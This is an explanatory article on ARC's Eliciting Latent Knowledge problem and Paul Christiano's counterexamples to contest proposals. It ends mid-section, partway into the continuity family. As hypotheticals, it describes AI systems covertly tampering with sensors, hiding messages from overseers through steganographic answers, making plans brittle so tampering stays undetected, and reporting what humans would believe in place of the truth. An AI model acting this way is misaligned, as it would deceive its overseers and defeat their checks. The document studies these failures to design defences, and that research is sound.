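# Paul Christiano's counterexamples to proposals for eliciting latent knowledge

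## The problem, the contest and what counts as a counterexample

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. The goal is to train a model to answer plain questions truthfully when its latent knowledge includes the answer but people can't check it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out the problem in a technical report in December 2021 and ran a prize contest for solutions in early 2022. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, ARC's researchers, responded to the proposals with counterexamples. Each counterexample describes a possible world in which the proposed training produces a model that gives clearly wrong answers. The counterexamples appeared in two posts, one just before the contest opened and one after it closed.

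### The diamond vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu explain the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) with a story about a vault. An AI runs a building full of sensors and actuators to keep a diamond safe from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the actuators. Inside the AI, a model called the predictor takes the footage so far and a possible series of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the AI carries them out. People judge which forecasts look good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure then tries many series of actions and picks one whose forecast the second model rates highly.

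The scoring is weak because people judge only the predicted camera images. Some plans swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond whatever happens. The predicted images for these plans look as good as those for plans that protect the diamond, so the scores don't steer the search away from them.

A predictor that correctly forecasts a picture of a diamond after a thief has stolen the real one must have represented the interference with the camera in some form, or its forecast would have been wrong. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's state (the internal activations it computes while forecasting) and answers questions about the world. For each plan, people could ask a truthful reporter whether the camera will show what is really in the room. If the answer is no, they could reject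 the plan without needing to understand how the interference worked.

The reporter is hard to train because people can supply correct answers only for situations they understand. The obvious first attempt is to have a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything it does, including some tampering too clumsy to miss. They then train the reporter on those cases and hope it still answers truthfully in harder ones.

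Two quite different reporters would do perfectly in that training. The direct translator, which is the one people want, puts what the predictor knows into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the predicted footage and reports that. The two reporters answer the question of whether the diamond is still on its pedestal as follows.

| What happens in the vault | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
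|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond (training case) | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view (training case) | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it after hacking the camera (later case) | Diamond | No | Yes |

To show how the direct translator and the human simulator work, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net. This is a network of variables, with arrows marking which depends on which, that can be used to calculate how probable each value is given the observations. The person's network might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The predictor's might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator searches the points until it finds the diamond, then checks which of the person's categories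 covers that spot. The human simulator takes only the footage, the actions and the forecast from the predictor, and runs the person's reasoning on them.

Since the two reporters give the same answers on all the training data, they have the same training error, and the data don't determine which one training will produce. Mistakes by the human labellers favour the simulator, because it reproduces them and scores well, while the translator is penalized for giving the true answer.

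### Builder and breaker

ARC works on the problem through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a test case, which is a concrete way the predictor and the world might be. The builder then states which reporter the strategy should produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter the strategy could produce instead. The builder may challenge this counterexample by asking for more detail and looking for an inconsistency, or by arguing that training would find the good reporter. If the challenge succeeds, the breaker needs a new test case. Otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy. In the vault example, the breaker wins a round by describing the human simulator.

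Christiano and colleagues run the contest entirely on paper. They count that as an advantage, because they can go through many strategies in the time it would take to implement one. But no experiment settles who has won a round, so the result depends a good deal on what they accept as a counterexample.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" sets three tests for a counterexample. Suppose the AI's plan replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, and the reporter answers that the diamond is in the room. First, the breaker must argue that the model understands the question, and it is enough that the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about diamonds and rooms. Second, the answer must be indisputably wrong. It is if the stone has left the building, but it might not be in a borderline case of "tampering". Third, the model must know that the answer is wrong. In the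 example it does, because it can predict the camera image correctly only by taking the swap into account.

The test of knowledge is the least firm of these, and Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no formal definition of knowledge. The main informal sign they offer is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact in question and improves the model's predictions. They argue that they can go ahead without a definition because every proposal so far fails in cases where nobody would seriously doubt that the model knew, which seems reasonable for the example of a stolen diamond.

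The breaker has an easier task than the builder. In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (2021), Christiano puts the burden of proof on the builder, who has to show that a suggested failure is impossible. The breaker's standard first move is to assume that the model gives whatever answers minimise the error measured in the builder's training, and then look for what goes wrong. ARC sums up this approach as "get what you train for".

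A solution must also add little computation. Christiano and colleagues compare it with the "unaligned benchmark", the same predictor trained with no attempt at honest reporting. Training with the reporter must take only slightly more computation than training the benchmark, and the finished model must run about as fast and predict about as well. They worry that systems that choose incomprehensible plans based on predicted results may be very effective, and that somebody will then build them whatever the risk. A safe version that needed many times more computation would do little to prevent this.

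This demand rules out many strategies, including the natural one of having AI assistants teach people everything the predictor has learned, so that they can understand any trick. Christiano and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that the assistants would be honest and competent, but object that the teaching might take far more computation than training the predictor did. For example, a model that could explain why a given protein folds as it does, as well as predict how it folds, could easily take much more computation to train than a future version of AlphaFold that only makes the predictions. So the "person" in ARC's counterexamples has already had all the AI help that the computation budget allows, and the human simulator imitates that well-informed person.

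In the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a reader asked whether ARC would regard the problem as solved if the limit on computation were dropped. That objection depends heavily on the limit, but dropping it might not be enough, because even with unlimited time and help, people might never work out the particular science that a trick relies on.

### The cost assumption

The direct translator seems easier to learn than the human simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person understands the world, whereas the translator only has to specify how each human concept corresponds to something in the predictor's state. A builder could exploit this difference by adding a penalty on complexity during training. Such a penalty is a regularizer, meant to favour one of several models that fit the data equally well.

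The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. Let *H* be the complexity of the human simulator, and *T*(*n*) the complexity of a direct translator for a predictor with *n* variables. *H* depends only on the person's model of the world, so it does not change as *n* grows. *T*(*n*) may keep growing, and Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper bound on it. Once *T*(*n*) is larger than *H*, the penalty favours the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter.

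They illustrate this with a predictor that represents the world as low-level physics, and a question about how many people are in the room. The translator has to work up from fields to atoms, then to molecules and so on up to people, and each extra layer makes it more complex. They concede that the example is not very realistic, and that the complexity could not grow forever, since the physical world is only finitely complex. They worry more about a predictor whose internal concepts are messy, neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours. They think it is already plausible that translating the inner workings of existing deep learning models would be complex.

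A similar but weaker argument applies to speed. If the predictor has 10^13 variables, answering almost any question may mean consulting a great many of them, and a penalty on computing time would then count against the translator. But the translator can reuse the reasoning the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to reason through the person's model for each question. The breaker therefore has to assume that this reasoning is fairly easy on the questions used in training. It cannot be easy in general, because nobody can read a well-encrypted message without the key. But the translator might not be able to read such a message either, in which case it gains no advantage. Christiano and colleagues say that this counterexample leaves much more hope than their earlier ones, because someone might yet devise training questions on which honest translation is quicker.

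Most of the counterexamples to the contest entries rely at some point on the assumption that the predictor may be so large and alien that translating it is more complex and slower than simulating a person. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) assumes that this is possible, but does not say that it is likely. In its contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), ARC wrote that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". Christiano likewise claims only that the failures in his first post are possible. He says that estimating their probability would be interesting, but that he is not attempting it. It is debatable whether a merely possible failure should rule out a proposal, but under ARC's rules it does.

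### The contest and the two posts

According to the *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* index page on the LessWrong forum, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published its technical report there on 14 December 2021, and Christiano's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* followed on 31 December. Christiano is the only named author of the second piece, which ARC also lists among his posts. It answers ideas from David Dalrymple (known as Davidad), Ramana Kumar, John Maxwell and "Rohin", presumably the alignment researcher Rohin Shah. They all hoped to expose tampering by adding sensors, running new experiments, or comparing suspicious plans with plans that tamper openly.

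The contest opened on 3 January 2022, with prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. Holden Karnofsky (2022) wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest was mostly a way to find researchers ARC might hire. ARC also retroactively awarded $5,000 to Dalrymple, $3,000 to Kumar, $2,000 to Maxwell and $1,000 to Yonadav Shavit for earlier proposals.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) listed nine features of a possible world that together defeated every strategy it had considered. An entrant could win at least $5,000 without solving the problem, by submitting a proposal that would work in a world with all nine features. The breaker would then have to assume something new to defeat it. An entrant could also argue that some of the features were impossible or contradicted one another. The top prize was for an idea new to ARC that either looked promising enough or required a new idea to break.

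Four of the nine features spell out the assumption about complexity and speed: translation may be arbitrarily complex and arbitrarily slow, while the person's model is simpler than the predictor's and easy to reason with. A fifth is that a short description may be enough to specify the predictor, however large it is, just as a few laws can specify a vast physical simulation. This defeats the technical report's strategy of preferring reporters that work with only one predictor. A human simulator could also work with only one predictor by storing the short description, checking the predictor against it, and giving nonsense answers if the two didn't match.

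Another feature is that the predictor may work out what people will believe before it works out what is true. For example, a thief might rig the camera first, then take the diamond only if no one can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people will believe the diamond is safe whether or not the thief goes on to take it. A reporter under pressure to answer early can therefore report that belief before the predictor has worked out whether the theft happens. The last three features concern covert tampering, which is interference that a person cannot notice. Such tampering can happen, there may be no later action that would reveal it, and it may have nothing recognisable in common with tampering that people can notice.

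The Alignment Research Center (ARC) originally planned to stop accepting entries at the end of January, but it extended the deadline to 15 February. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022) reports that ARC judged 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000. The largest prize, $20,000, went to Sam Marks. Karnofsky also entered and would have received $15,000 if he had not been on ARC's board.

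The final figures are in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the second of the two posts, dated 9 March 2022. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000. The average prize was about $7,800, and the largest was well below the $50,000 on offer. ARC wrote that most entries explored approaches it had also considered.

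A proposal could win a prize even if ARC had a counterexample to it, as long as the counterexample needed a substantial further assumption about the world. ARC describes a counterexample to each of the winning families. The better entries got an honorable mention if their counterexamples needed only an assumption already on the list or a trivial extra one. ARC admitted that it made many fuzzy judgment calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, so whether a proposal won a prize or a mention is only a rough guide to how hard it was to break.

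The Alignment Research Center (ARC) lists this second post under Mark Xu, but the post uses "we" throughout. Karnofsky described ARC in January 2022 as consisting of Christiano and Xu, so "we" presumably means the two of them. The post covers about 90% of the submissions, including reporters rewarded for being useful to another AI and reporters whose answers must change continuously. For entries that added sensors or made sensors harder to tamper with, it mostly refers back to Christiano's post of 31 December.

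## Proposals to expose tampering with more sensors and experiments

The human simulator gives wrong answers because clever tampering can fool a person who sees only the camera footage. An obvious remedy is to give that person more evidence. In his December 2021 post for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano describes four such strategies. They rest on the hope that some extra sensor or experiment, perhaps designed with an AI's help, would reveal the tampering, and the hope that covert tampering resembles tampering that people can notice. He grants that both hopes may hold in practice, and doubts that anyone expected the proposals to survive every counterexample.

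### Sensors held back from the AI

John Maxwell proposed installing a second sensor in the vault on a closed circuit and keeping it out of the AI's model of the building. An AI that fakes the camera image would have no reason to fake a sensor it doesn't know about, so secretly checking the second sensor should show whether the diamond is really there. Maxwell compared this to held-out data in machine learning, which developers keep out of training and use to test the finished model. He noted that the AI's model might come to include the second sensor anyway, especially if developers keep checking it while they adjust the system.

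Christiano considers a version in which people see the extra readings before they answer the questions used to train the reporter. They then catch some tampering that they would have missed with only the camera, and a reporter that imitates a person with only the camera gets those cases wrong. But a human simulator can still get them right by predicting the readings of all the sensors and reporting what a person would conclude from them. This need not take much more computation than the original simulator, provided the AI can easily work out which sensors exist, either by noticing them or by learning what the owner has done in the past. The AI doesn't have to be right about every sensor, because when it is unsure whether one exists, it can predict what the sensor would show and assume that the person sees that too.

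A commenter who is apparently Maxwell replied that the operators control what data the AI gets. If all the data dates from before the new sensor went in, and leaves out the operators' own past actions, the AI is unlikely to learn a policy that allows for that particular sensor. The commenter then restated Christiano's worry as a problem about functions. Let *A* be the AI's actions, S1 the camera readings and S2 the readings of the second sensor:

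- H1(*A*, S1) is what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the camera readings.
- H2(*A*, S1, S2) is what a person would believe after seeing the second sensor as well.
- H1′(*A*, S1) = H2(*A*, S1, P(*A*, S1)), where P predicts the second sensor's readings from the actions and the camera.

H1′ needs no more input than H1, but it can match answers that people gave when they could see both sensors' readings. If training produces H1′ and the search for plans then relies on it, plans that fool both sensors score well.

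Maxwell suggested fixing this by training a function on all three inputs, using staged cases in which S2 contradicts what the actions and the camera suggest and the correct label agrees with S2. The operators would then score plans by giving this function a fixed recording from S2 in which nothing happens. The score would not depend on the real S2, so no plan could raise its score by tampering with that sensor, and the operators could still use it as a check.

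Christiano doesn't seem to have answered this proposal, which Maxwell called half-baked. It has at least one difficulty, because the function has learned to rely on S2 over all other information about S2's surroundings. If S2 monitors the diamond, a recording of an undisturbed diamond may lead the function to rate every plan as safe, and the scores would no longer guide the search. If S2 monitors something else, it is a weaker check on the diamond.

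John Wentworth developed a simpler version, without a reporter, in *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* (2022). The predictor forecasts every sensor, but the planner, which searches for plans, gets its score from only some of them. People compare the forecasts for the two groups and treat a mismatch as a sign of tampering. A plan that fakes only the scored sensors gets the same score as one that fakes them all, so the planner will choose the first plan if faking the other sensors takes any extra effort.

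Readers of Wentworth's post found two weaknesses. First, a plan may fool the held-out sensors by accident, as when a screen placed well away from two neighbouring cameras blocks the view of both. Adding more scored cameras makes this worse, because a fake diamond then becomes the easiest way to fool them. Second, the check becomes less reliable with repeated use. If engineers redesign the system after each mismatch until the mismatches stop, they may end up with a system that fools both groups of sensors. Wentworth agreed with a reader who said that the check could be used only once, though another argued that its value would decline gradually. The method also assumes that only the planner tampers with sensors, but an outside thief has reason to deceive the owner too and may fake all the sensors. Wentworth's version avoids Christiano's counterexample, but only by giving up on a reporter that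 answers questions.

### Sensors that exist only in a description

Because the AI can find a real sensor, Maxwell next proposed asking about sensors that nobody has installed. During training, the operators put a sensor in random places and describe each placement with six numbers, three for its position and three for the direction it faces. The model learns to predict the readings from the description. Afterwards, people can ask what a sensor would show from any point in the vault, and an AI can search for "pivotal" sensors, whose readings would change a person's verdict on a plan. Tampering would then go unnoticed only if it looked convincing from every viewpoint anyone might ask about.

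Maxwell also suggested describing sensors that nobody knows how to build, such as one that detects hacking. The most extreme example was a sensor that measures the probability that the diamond is in the vault, given the AI's latent knowledge. Maxwell wondered whether this just moved the problem elsewhere.

Christiano calls the trained model Predict+. In training, every description it receives belongs to a real sensor, so it may learn to forecast what will appear in the data given that somebody typed in that description. If it is then given a description of a camera in the north corner, and knows that there is no such camera, the most likely explanation is that something odd has happened to the data, and its forecast could be almost anything. Christiano thinks this may well be the most natural behaviour for a predictor that understands the world. The intended answer would require it to reason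 about a situation it knows to be false, which no training example required. Assuming that the camera exists would not help much either, because with strong evidence to the contrary the model's predictions might become very strange.

Maxwell, apparently the commenter again, pointed out that this failure would be much easier to notice than a human simulator, since a request for footage from a missing camera might just return static. Maxwell also proposed using altered data to train the model out of this failure. For example, the operators could film the vault, install a microphone, film the vault again, and then train the model to predict the microphone's recording from the first film, which shows no microphone. A model that produces nonsense for absent sensors would do badly on such examples.

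The same trick could supply readings for impossible sensors. Suppose a person stands in front of three boxes, thinks for a moment and opens box Y. The operators add a reading from a "telepathic sensor", timed just before the person moves, showing that the person intends to open box Y. The operators could also teach the model what an untampered sensor would show. They could let a robot arm disable a microphone, then swap in a new one themselves, cut the swap out of the film and join the two recordings.

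Christiano answered that a model trained this way could learn to predict whatever process produced the data. The operators can write the telepathic reading because they saw which box the person opened, so a model that predicts what the operators will write fits that example perfectly. In a case of tampering that the operators don't understand, it still predicts what they would write, which makes it a human simulator again. Maxwell had partly foreseen this and suggested training a classifier to tell doctored sequences from real ones, then improving the fakes until the classifier couldn't tell them apart. That would make the doctoring harder to detect, but the operators could still fake only things they understood.

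Christiano took the suggestion of removing some of the model's knowledge more seriously, for instance everything about some real type of sensor. A model with little enough knowledge of what people can measure might have to treat anything as discoverable, which would make truthful answers the safe choice. But he doubted that anyone could remove all knowledge of a type of sensor without damaging the model. A model with extensive knowledge of human civilization will probably include the fact that people can build microphones. It could also still distinguish a microphone, which is consistent with the rest of its knowledge, from an invisible camera that nobody can touch, which isn't.

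In its contest announcement, the Alignment Research Center similarly said it suspected that better data alone couldn't solve ELK and that training would probably have to reward or penalize something about the model's internal structure. It acknowledged that it could be wrong, most plausibly if someone found a way to use the AI itself to make the training objective hard to game.

The other counterexample to hypothetical sensors applies even if Predict+ handles absent sensors perfectly. Christiano imagines that the AI has secretly built tiny machines that take apart the objects in the room and replace them with imitations. If someone breaks an egg, the machines make the sound of cracking and produce a yolk. In a more realistic version, the AI looks for sensors and tampers with any it finds. If people ask what a camera in the north corner would have shown, the correct answer may be "a diamond",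 because the AI would have found that camera and tampered with it too.

One commenter asked whether tampering is bad at all if nobody can ever tell the difference and it leaves people's sanity intact. Nobody seems to have answered. The question has some force when only a diamond is at stake, but much less if the machines have replaced a person.

One retroactive prize-winner, apparently Yonadav Shavit, gave the most detailed reply, which proposed using only sensors that people could build. A separate AI writes step-by-step instructions for building a sensor, and the predictor forecasts a world in which people have followed them. Because the sensor exists in that world, nothing would lead the predictor to treat its description as a mistake. Engineers could test each design beforehand in many known situations. Shavit also thought the range of possible sensors was large but finite, since they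 vary in only a few ways, such as wavelength, scale and density.

Shavit relied on an AI called the "terrifier" to choose the sensors. It searches for those whose readings would make a person most likely to reject the plan, and it must explain in under five pages how the readings fit together, so that a committee can check that it isn't frightening people without good reason. Some of the sensors would pair an intervention with an observation, for example by predicting what happens to a bystander who walks into the room. Shavit argued that some small enough sensor would detect the tiny machines before they were all active and had eaten it, and asked for a specific example of harm that no small set of futuristic sensors could reveal.

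That reply also seems to have gone unanswered. It deals fairly well with the problem of absent sensors, but it faces an objection Christiano had raised in a comment on Maxwell's original proposal. If the useful readings have to come from real sensors, the builder is again hoping that an AI can't tamper with all of them. Shavit's argument about timing is a reason to think it can't. The breaker could still suppose that the machines assemble outside the sensors' range, or that their early stages look harmless to anyone who sees the readings. ARC's rules require the builder to rule this out, whereas Shavit had asked the breaker for a concrete example.

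### Experiments after the fact

People could also wait until the AI has acted and then investigate. If the owner wrongly believes that the diamond is in the room, a second AI could design an experiment to show that it isn't, perhaps by helping the owner build an X-ray machine that reveals an empty pedestal. The owner would not need to understand how the theft happened. Christiano saw much the same core idea in proposals by Dalrymple and Kumar and in Maxwell's pivotal sensors.

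An experiment requires people to do something in the world and observe the result, and Christiano supposes that the AI has interfered with one or the other. The instruments may be compromised in a way that no further action can repair. Or the actuators may be, so that people who think they are watching an experiment see something else entirely. A builder might answer by running the experiments through the AI's own sensors and actuators, since interfering with those would leave the AI unable to act. Christiano gives three reasons why this may not work:

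- The AI may no longer depend on its original equipment, because it has built other tools or copies of itself.
- It may keep its sensors useful to itself while making them look innocent to people, for instance by hiding information in the fine numerical detail of a harmless-looking video.
- It may have a motive to tamper even at the cost of its own ability to act.

Tampering this thorough is also a problem for the breaker, because a counterexample to ELK requires the model to know the true answer. *Is ELK enough?*, a write-up of joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, describes a plan that undetectably tampers with every sensor and feeds in the data that would have appeared if the AI had done nothing. Some reasonable predictors would then answer that the diamond is in the vault, wherever it really was. Wentworth notes that a predictor may never work out whether a thief has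 taken the diamond if the readings will be identical either way. A direct translator can report only what the predictor has worked out.

Christiano's counterexample therefore requires the predictor to keep track of the diamond even though the diamond no longer affects the forecast. This is an extra assumption, though it could hold, for instance if the predictor simulates the whole room in detail. The breaker's argument is stronger when the question is about the camera, because the predictor usually has to account for the interference to predict the footage correctly.

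Even if the instruments work, the experiment itself may tamper with them. An AI rewarded for finding evidence of trouble could propose actions that interfere with a working camera and make it show something alarming. If it can do this in any room, people can't use alarming results to tell whether anyone had tampered beforehand. People could allow only experiments simple enough for them to understand fully, but then an unaided human experimenter would be competing against a very powerful manipulator.

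A better idea is to look at how long the experiment takes. Exposing tampering that has already happened should take fewer steps than creating alarming evidence from scratch, so people could treat a room as suspicious if a short series of actions produces such evidence. Christiano gives a numerical example in which this test fails. Suppose that after an AI spends 10*N* + 100 steps tampering with the sensors, it takes *N* steps to undo the work and reveal what happened. A simple attempt takes 200 steps and can be undone in 10. Producing alarming evidence in an untouched room by the same simple method would take 200 steps, so the test correctly identifies the tampered room. But the longer the AI tampers, the more steps it takes to expose the tampering, and eventually this takes more steps than creating alarming evidence in an untouched room.

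| Steps spent tampering | Steps to undo it | Compared with 200 steps of fresh tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | Much shorter: the room looks suspicious |
| 1,100 | 100 | Shorter: the room still looks suspicious |
| 2,100 | 200 | Equal: the test can't tell |
| 2,110 | 201 | Longer: the room looks safer than an untouched one |

Christiano puts the reversal at 1,100 steps, where he says that the 100 steps of undoing exceed the number needed to tamper from scratch. This is a slip, because the shortest tampering his formula allows also takes 100 steps, and his own simple attempt takes 200. Measured against that attempt, the reversal comes at 2,110 steps.

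The argument still holds after the correction because the number of steps needed for fresh tampering stays the same, while the number needed to undo the tampering grows by one for every ten steps the AI adds. If fresh tampering takes *C* steps, any AI that tampers for more than 10*C* + 100 steps will pass the test. A builder could forbid plans longer than 2,000 steps, but the breaker can choose a case in which the number of steps needed to undo the tampering grows faster.

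The example also assumes that people can't tamper afresh in the heavily tampered room, perhaps because the AI now controls everything they see. If they could still do it in 200 steps, the test would fail too, because that room would look just as suspicious as an untouched one. A search that rejects suspicious rooms would make matters worse, since it would throw out the plans with mild tampering and keep those with the most.

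### Likeness to visible tampering

If no experiment can expose the tampering once it is complete, people might still catch it halfway. A plan for covert tampering may begin with the same steps as a plan for visible tampering, so interrupting it would show that something is wrong. More generally, the two plans may be nearly identical. Someone who replaces a camera feed has to specify what the camera will show, and a small change to that specification might produce a physically impossible picture. People could then reject the original plan because it resembles the altered one, without knowing how either works. This is perhaps the most attractive of the four strategies, since people only have to recognise tampering they can see.

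Christiano replies that a plan may be brittle, meaning that any small change to it results in no tampering at all. In his extreme example, the AI first computes a hash of its next 50,000 actions. A hash is a short string calculated from a longer input, and with a good hash function almost any change to the input gives a different string. The AI then installs a device that cuts the power to its motors unless the hash of its actions matches the stored one. Changing action 34,279 might otherwise have turned covert tampering into visible tampering, but with the device the change shuts the AI down and nobody sees any tampering.

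The example needs a small repair because nobody can compute a single hash of 50,000 actions until all of them are known. The device must either receive the whole plan in advance or check a separate hash at each step, and either would be easy to arrange. A builder might also object that a robot that stops working whenever anyone alters its plan is suspicious in itself.

That objection applies less to Christiano's more realistic example. In a chaotic environment, a small change at step 17 may affect which actions are possible at step 140. Even if only the last steps determine what the camera shows, the AI has to prepare for them from the start, so the plans for covert and visible tampering may differ at almost every step. The plans may still share some abstract similarity that is meaningful to the AI, but a person comparing the two lists of movements would see nothing in common.

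The strategy could fail even if brittle plans are very rare among all the ways of tampering with a camera. The search considers many plans, and people reject every one that looks like tampering. Any brittle plans it considers will pass this filter, and the AI may carry one out.

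## Proposals to train the reporter differently: usefulness to another AI, continuity and others

Adding sensors doesn't get rid of the human simulator, because a reporter can imitate a person who sees every sensor. The prize-winning entries mostly changed the reporter's training instead, so that translating the predictor's state would score better than imitating a person. The Alignment Research Center sorted the winners into six families and described a counterexample to each. It listed 16 people or teams under one family, rewarding the reporter for being useful to another AI, and 13 under the other five combined.

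### Usefulness to another AI

The idea grew out of a simpler proposal from some entrants, a regularizer that rewards varied answers. They proposed it because the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage looks the same, whether or not the diamond is still there. The regularizer could measure how hard the answers are to predict, or how much they change when the predictor's state changes.

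But a reporter can vary its answers without translating anything. Suppose a person who has watched the footage would think it 70% likely that the guard is awake. The reporter can use some digits from the predictor's state as random numbers and answer "yes" 70% of the time. It can settle every other open question the same way, so that its answers form one possible story that fits the footage. The answers change with the state but reveal nothing about the real guard. This reporter takes little more computation than an ordinary human simulator, so the breaker needs only the usual assumption that translation takes a lot of computation. The best entries of this kind got honorable mentions.

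The natural next step is to reward only variation that carries usable information. An auxiliary AI uses the reporter's answers for some task, and the reporter's reward depends on how well the task goes. In most entries the task was to guess the predictor's activations, and in others it was to forecast observations or to attack or defend sensors. The strategy is most plausible if the auxiliary AI has limited computing power. The randomizing reporter's answers contain some information about the digits behind them, but recovering the digits could take far too much work, whereas an honest answer such as "the diamond is in the robber's bag" is useful at once.

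Rewarding the reporter for being useful to a person would work less well. The human simulator's answers already take all the predicted footage into account, so they are more useful than true answers to someone trying to forecast that footage.

In *ELK contest submission* (2022), Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar used the predictor itself as the auxiliary AI. Their system builds a picture of the world from the first half of a video. It must then forecast the second half using the answers it gets from questioning a reporter that has access to this picture. A human simulator would report only what a person could infer, whereas a direct translator would report everything in the picture that can be put in human terms. If some of the training videos require superhuman understanding to forecast, the translator should produce better forecasts. The forecasts may still suffer because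 the system can't use knowledge that human terms don't cover, but Krakovna and colleagues hoped that a high-level summary would usually be enough.

All these schemes reward the reporter for getting information across, and honesty may not be the best way to do that. The reporter could use steganography, which means hiding a message in answers that look ordinary. It could vary its phrasing without changing the meaning, or it could make up answers to questions that people can't settle. Suppose there are 20 independent yes/no questions of this kind, and the true answer to each is "yes" 90% of the time. The auxiliary AI could have guessed most of the honest answers, so together they carry only

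20 × (−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 9.4 bits.

A reporter can send the auxiliary AI 20 bits by using each answer as one digit of a code, regardless of whether the answer is true. Limiting the auxiliary AI's computing power doesn't help, because a simple code takes little computation to decode. ARC thought that a reporter could essentially always send information this way, so an entry to which this counterexample applied got only an honorable mention.

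Many entrants had anticipated the problem. Some stripped out the phrasing or asked only questions with a few possible answers. Others added consistency checks, so that a reporter could not answer both that the guard slept all night and that the guard raised the alarm at midnight. Krakovna and colleagues suggested penalizing long answers and answers with high entropy, the unpredictability measured in bits in the calculation above. On those figures, the penalty would apply to 20 bits for the code and 9.4 for honest answers. This discourages a reporter from filling every answer with code, but a reporter limited to 9.4 bits can still send whichever bits are most useful for guessing activations, and those may have nothing to do with the diamond.

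A more elaborate form of steganography passes the consistency checks. After watching the footage, a person would find many complete stories about the vault plausible. If there are about a million equally plausible ones (2²⁰), the reporter can send 20 bits by picking one, and its answers will be consistent because they all describe that story.

It is much less clear that this is feasible, because the reporter has to find a coherent story that spells out its message, and the auxiliary AI has to work backwards from the answers. The breaker must therefore assume a world in which both are easy. In an extreme case, the reporter could put the message into its answers about the dark side of the moon, which nothing else constrains. A builder can prevent that by asking only about the vault. But where a person considers tampering possible, the footage leaves a great deal about the vault open, and the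 reporter can even use its answer about whether tampering took place to carry its message. ARC counted the breaker's assumption as a substantial new one about the world, so it gave prizes to the entries that only this counterexample could break.

Hoagy Cunningham, another winner in this family, later proposed a way to remove the codes (*note taking without hidden messages*, 2022). Two networks that learn separately should use ordinary language in much the same way, but nothing would lead them to invent the same code. Cunningham would penalize a message by −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂), where *p*₁ is its probability under an earlier copy of the same network and *p*₂ is its probability under the other network. If both are 0.5, the penalty is about 1.4. If *p*₂ falls to 0.001, as it might for an unfamiliar code, the penalty rises to about 7.6. Cunningham worried that the groundwork for the codes would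 survive, so they could return quickly once ordinary training resumed. Some ways of hiding information might also be natural enough for both networks to find.

A related strategy has the predictor hand over part of its reasoning to a second AI that thinks in human terms. The reporter translates the predictor's state, the second AI reasons from that translation, and the predictor uses the result. Honest translation should save the predictor some work, whereas a human simulator would have to do all the person's reasoning before it could describe anything. In the counterexample, the predictor needs the result of some calculation. Its reporter describes a room where a computer in the corner is running that calculation and the output will decide what happens next. The second AI then has to do the calculation to work out what follows, which is very useful to the predictor even though the description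 has almost nothing to do with the real room.

### The generative model proposed by "P"

An anonymous entrant known as "P" reversed the direction of the auxiliary task. P's model learns to generate the predictor's state from a question and its answer, using cases that people have labelled correctly. To answer a new question *Q* about a state *z*, it compares the possible answers *A* using Bayes' rule:

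P(*A* | *Q*, *z*) ∝ P(*A* | *Q*) × P(*z* | *Q*, *A*).

If "yes" and "no" start out equally likely, and the state is ten times as probable given "yes" as given "no", the model answers "yes" with probability 10/11, or about 91%.

P expected a complexity penalty to favour honesty here. Given the answer "the diamond is on the pedestal", a direct generator produces the predictor's representation of a diamond. The dishonest alternative has to compute all the worlds in which a person would give that answer, including those with a screen in front of the camera. Since the training labels are all correct, this extra computation doesn't improve its score. Steganography doesn't either, because people give the answers and the model scores best when its probabilities match the real frequencies.

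In the comments on the prize results, P argued that ARC had wrongly treated this proposal as one that a randomizing or steganographic reporter could break. Christiano replied that he might have misunderstood it. He first suggested that the model could run a person's reasoning forward to get a picture consistent with the answer, then fill in the remaining activations at random. P pointed out that random activations would score very badly. They eventually agreed to discuss a version that uses a variational autoencoder, a type of generative model, with a penalty on large weights. Christiano thought this more promising than the versions that steganography defeats, but he was a little worried that a single answer carries so little information about a huge state that the model might not use it.

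He then sketched a possible counterexample. Suppose the model generates the state in roughly the order in which events happen. At first it treats the human answer as reliable, and so assigns a low probability to covert tampering. If the state shows covert tampering anyway, the model treats the person as someone who may well have been fooled, and stops using the answer to predict what follows. The rest of the state is then about equally probable given "yes" or "no", so comparing the two probabilities no longer reveals whether the thief took the diamond. P replied that this behavior would not help a model in training, but later withdrew the reply. Christiano said that his sketch was not yet a formal description, and that the proposal seemed somewhat harder to break than one of ARC's earlier proposals. It therefore held up better than most entries, though P had not shown that training would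 find the direct generator.

### Continuity

The next family of proposals penalizes a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world has changed only a little, which is almost the opposite of rewarding varied answers. Sam Marks was the only winner in this family.

Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a screen that shows a film of the untouched room. The screen takes 1 second to go up on the first attempt, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. If the camera takes 300 pictures a second, at least one picture will catch the screen going up on the ninth attempt, which takes 1/256 of a second. On the tenth, which takes 1/512 of a second, the screen can go up entirely between two pictures.

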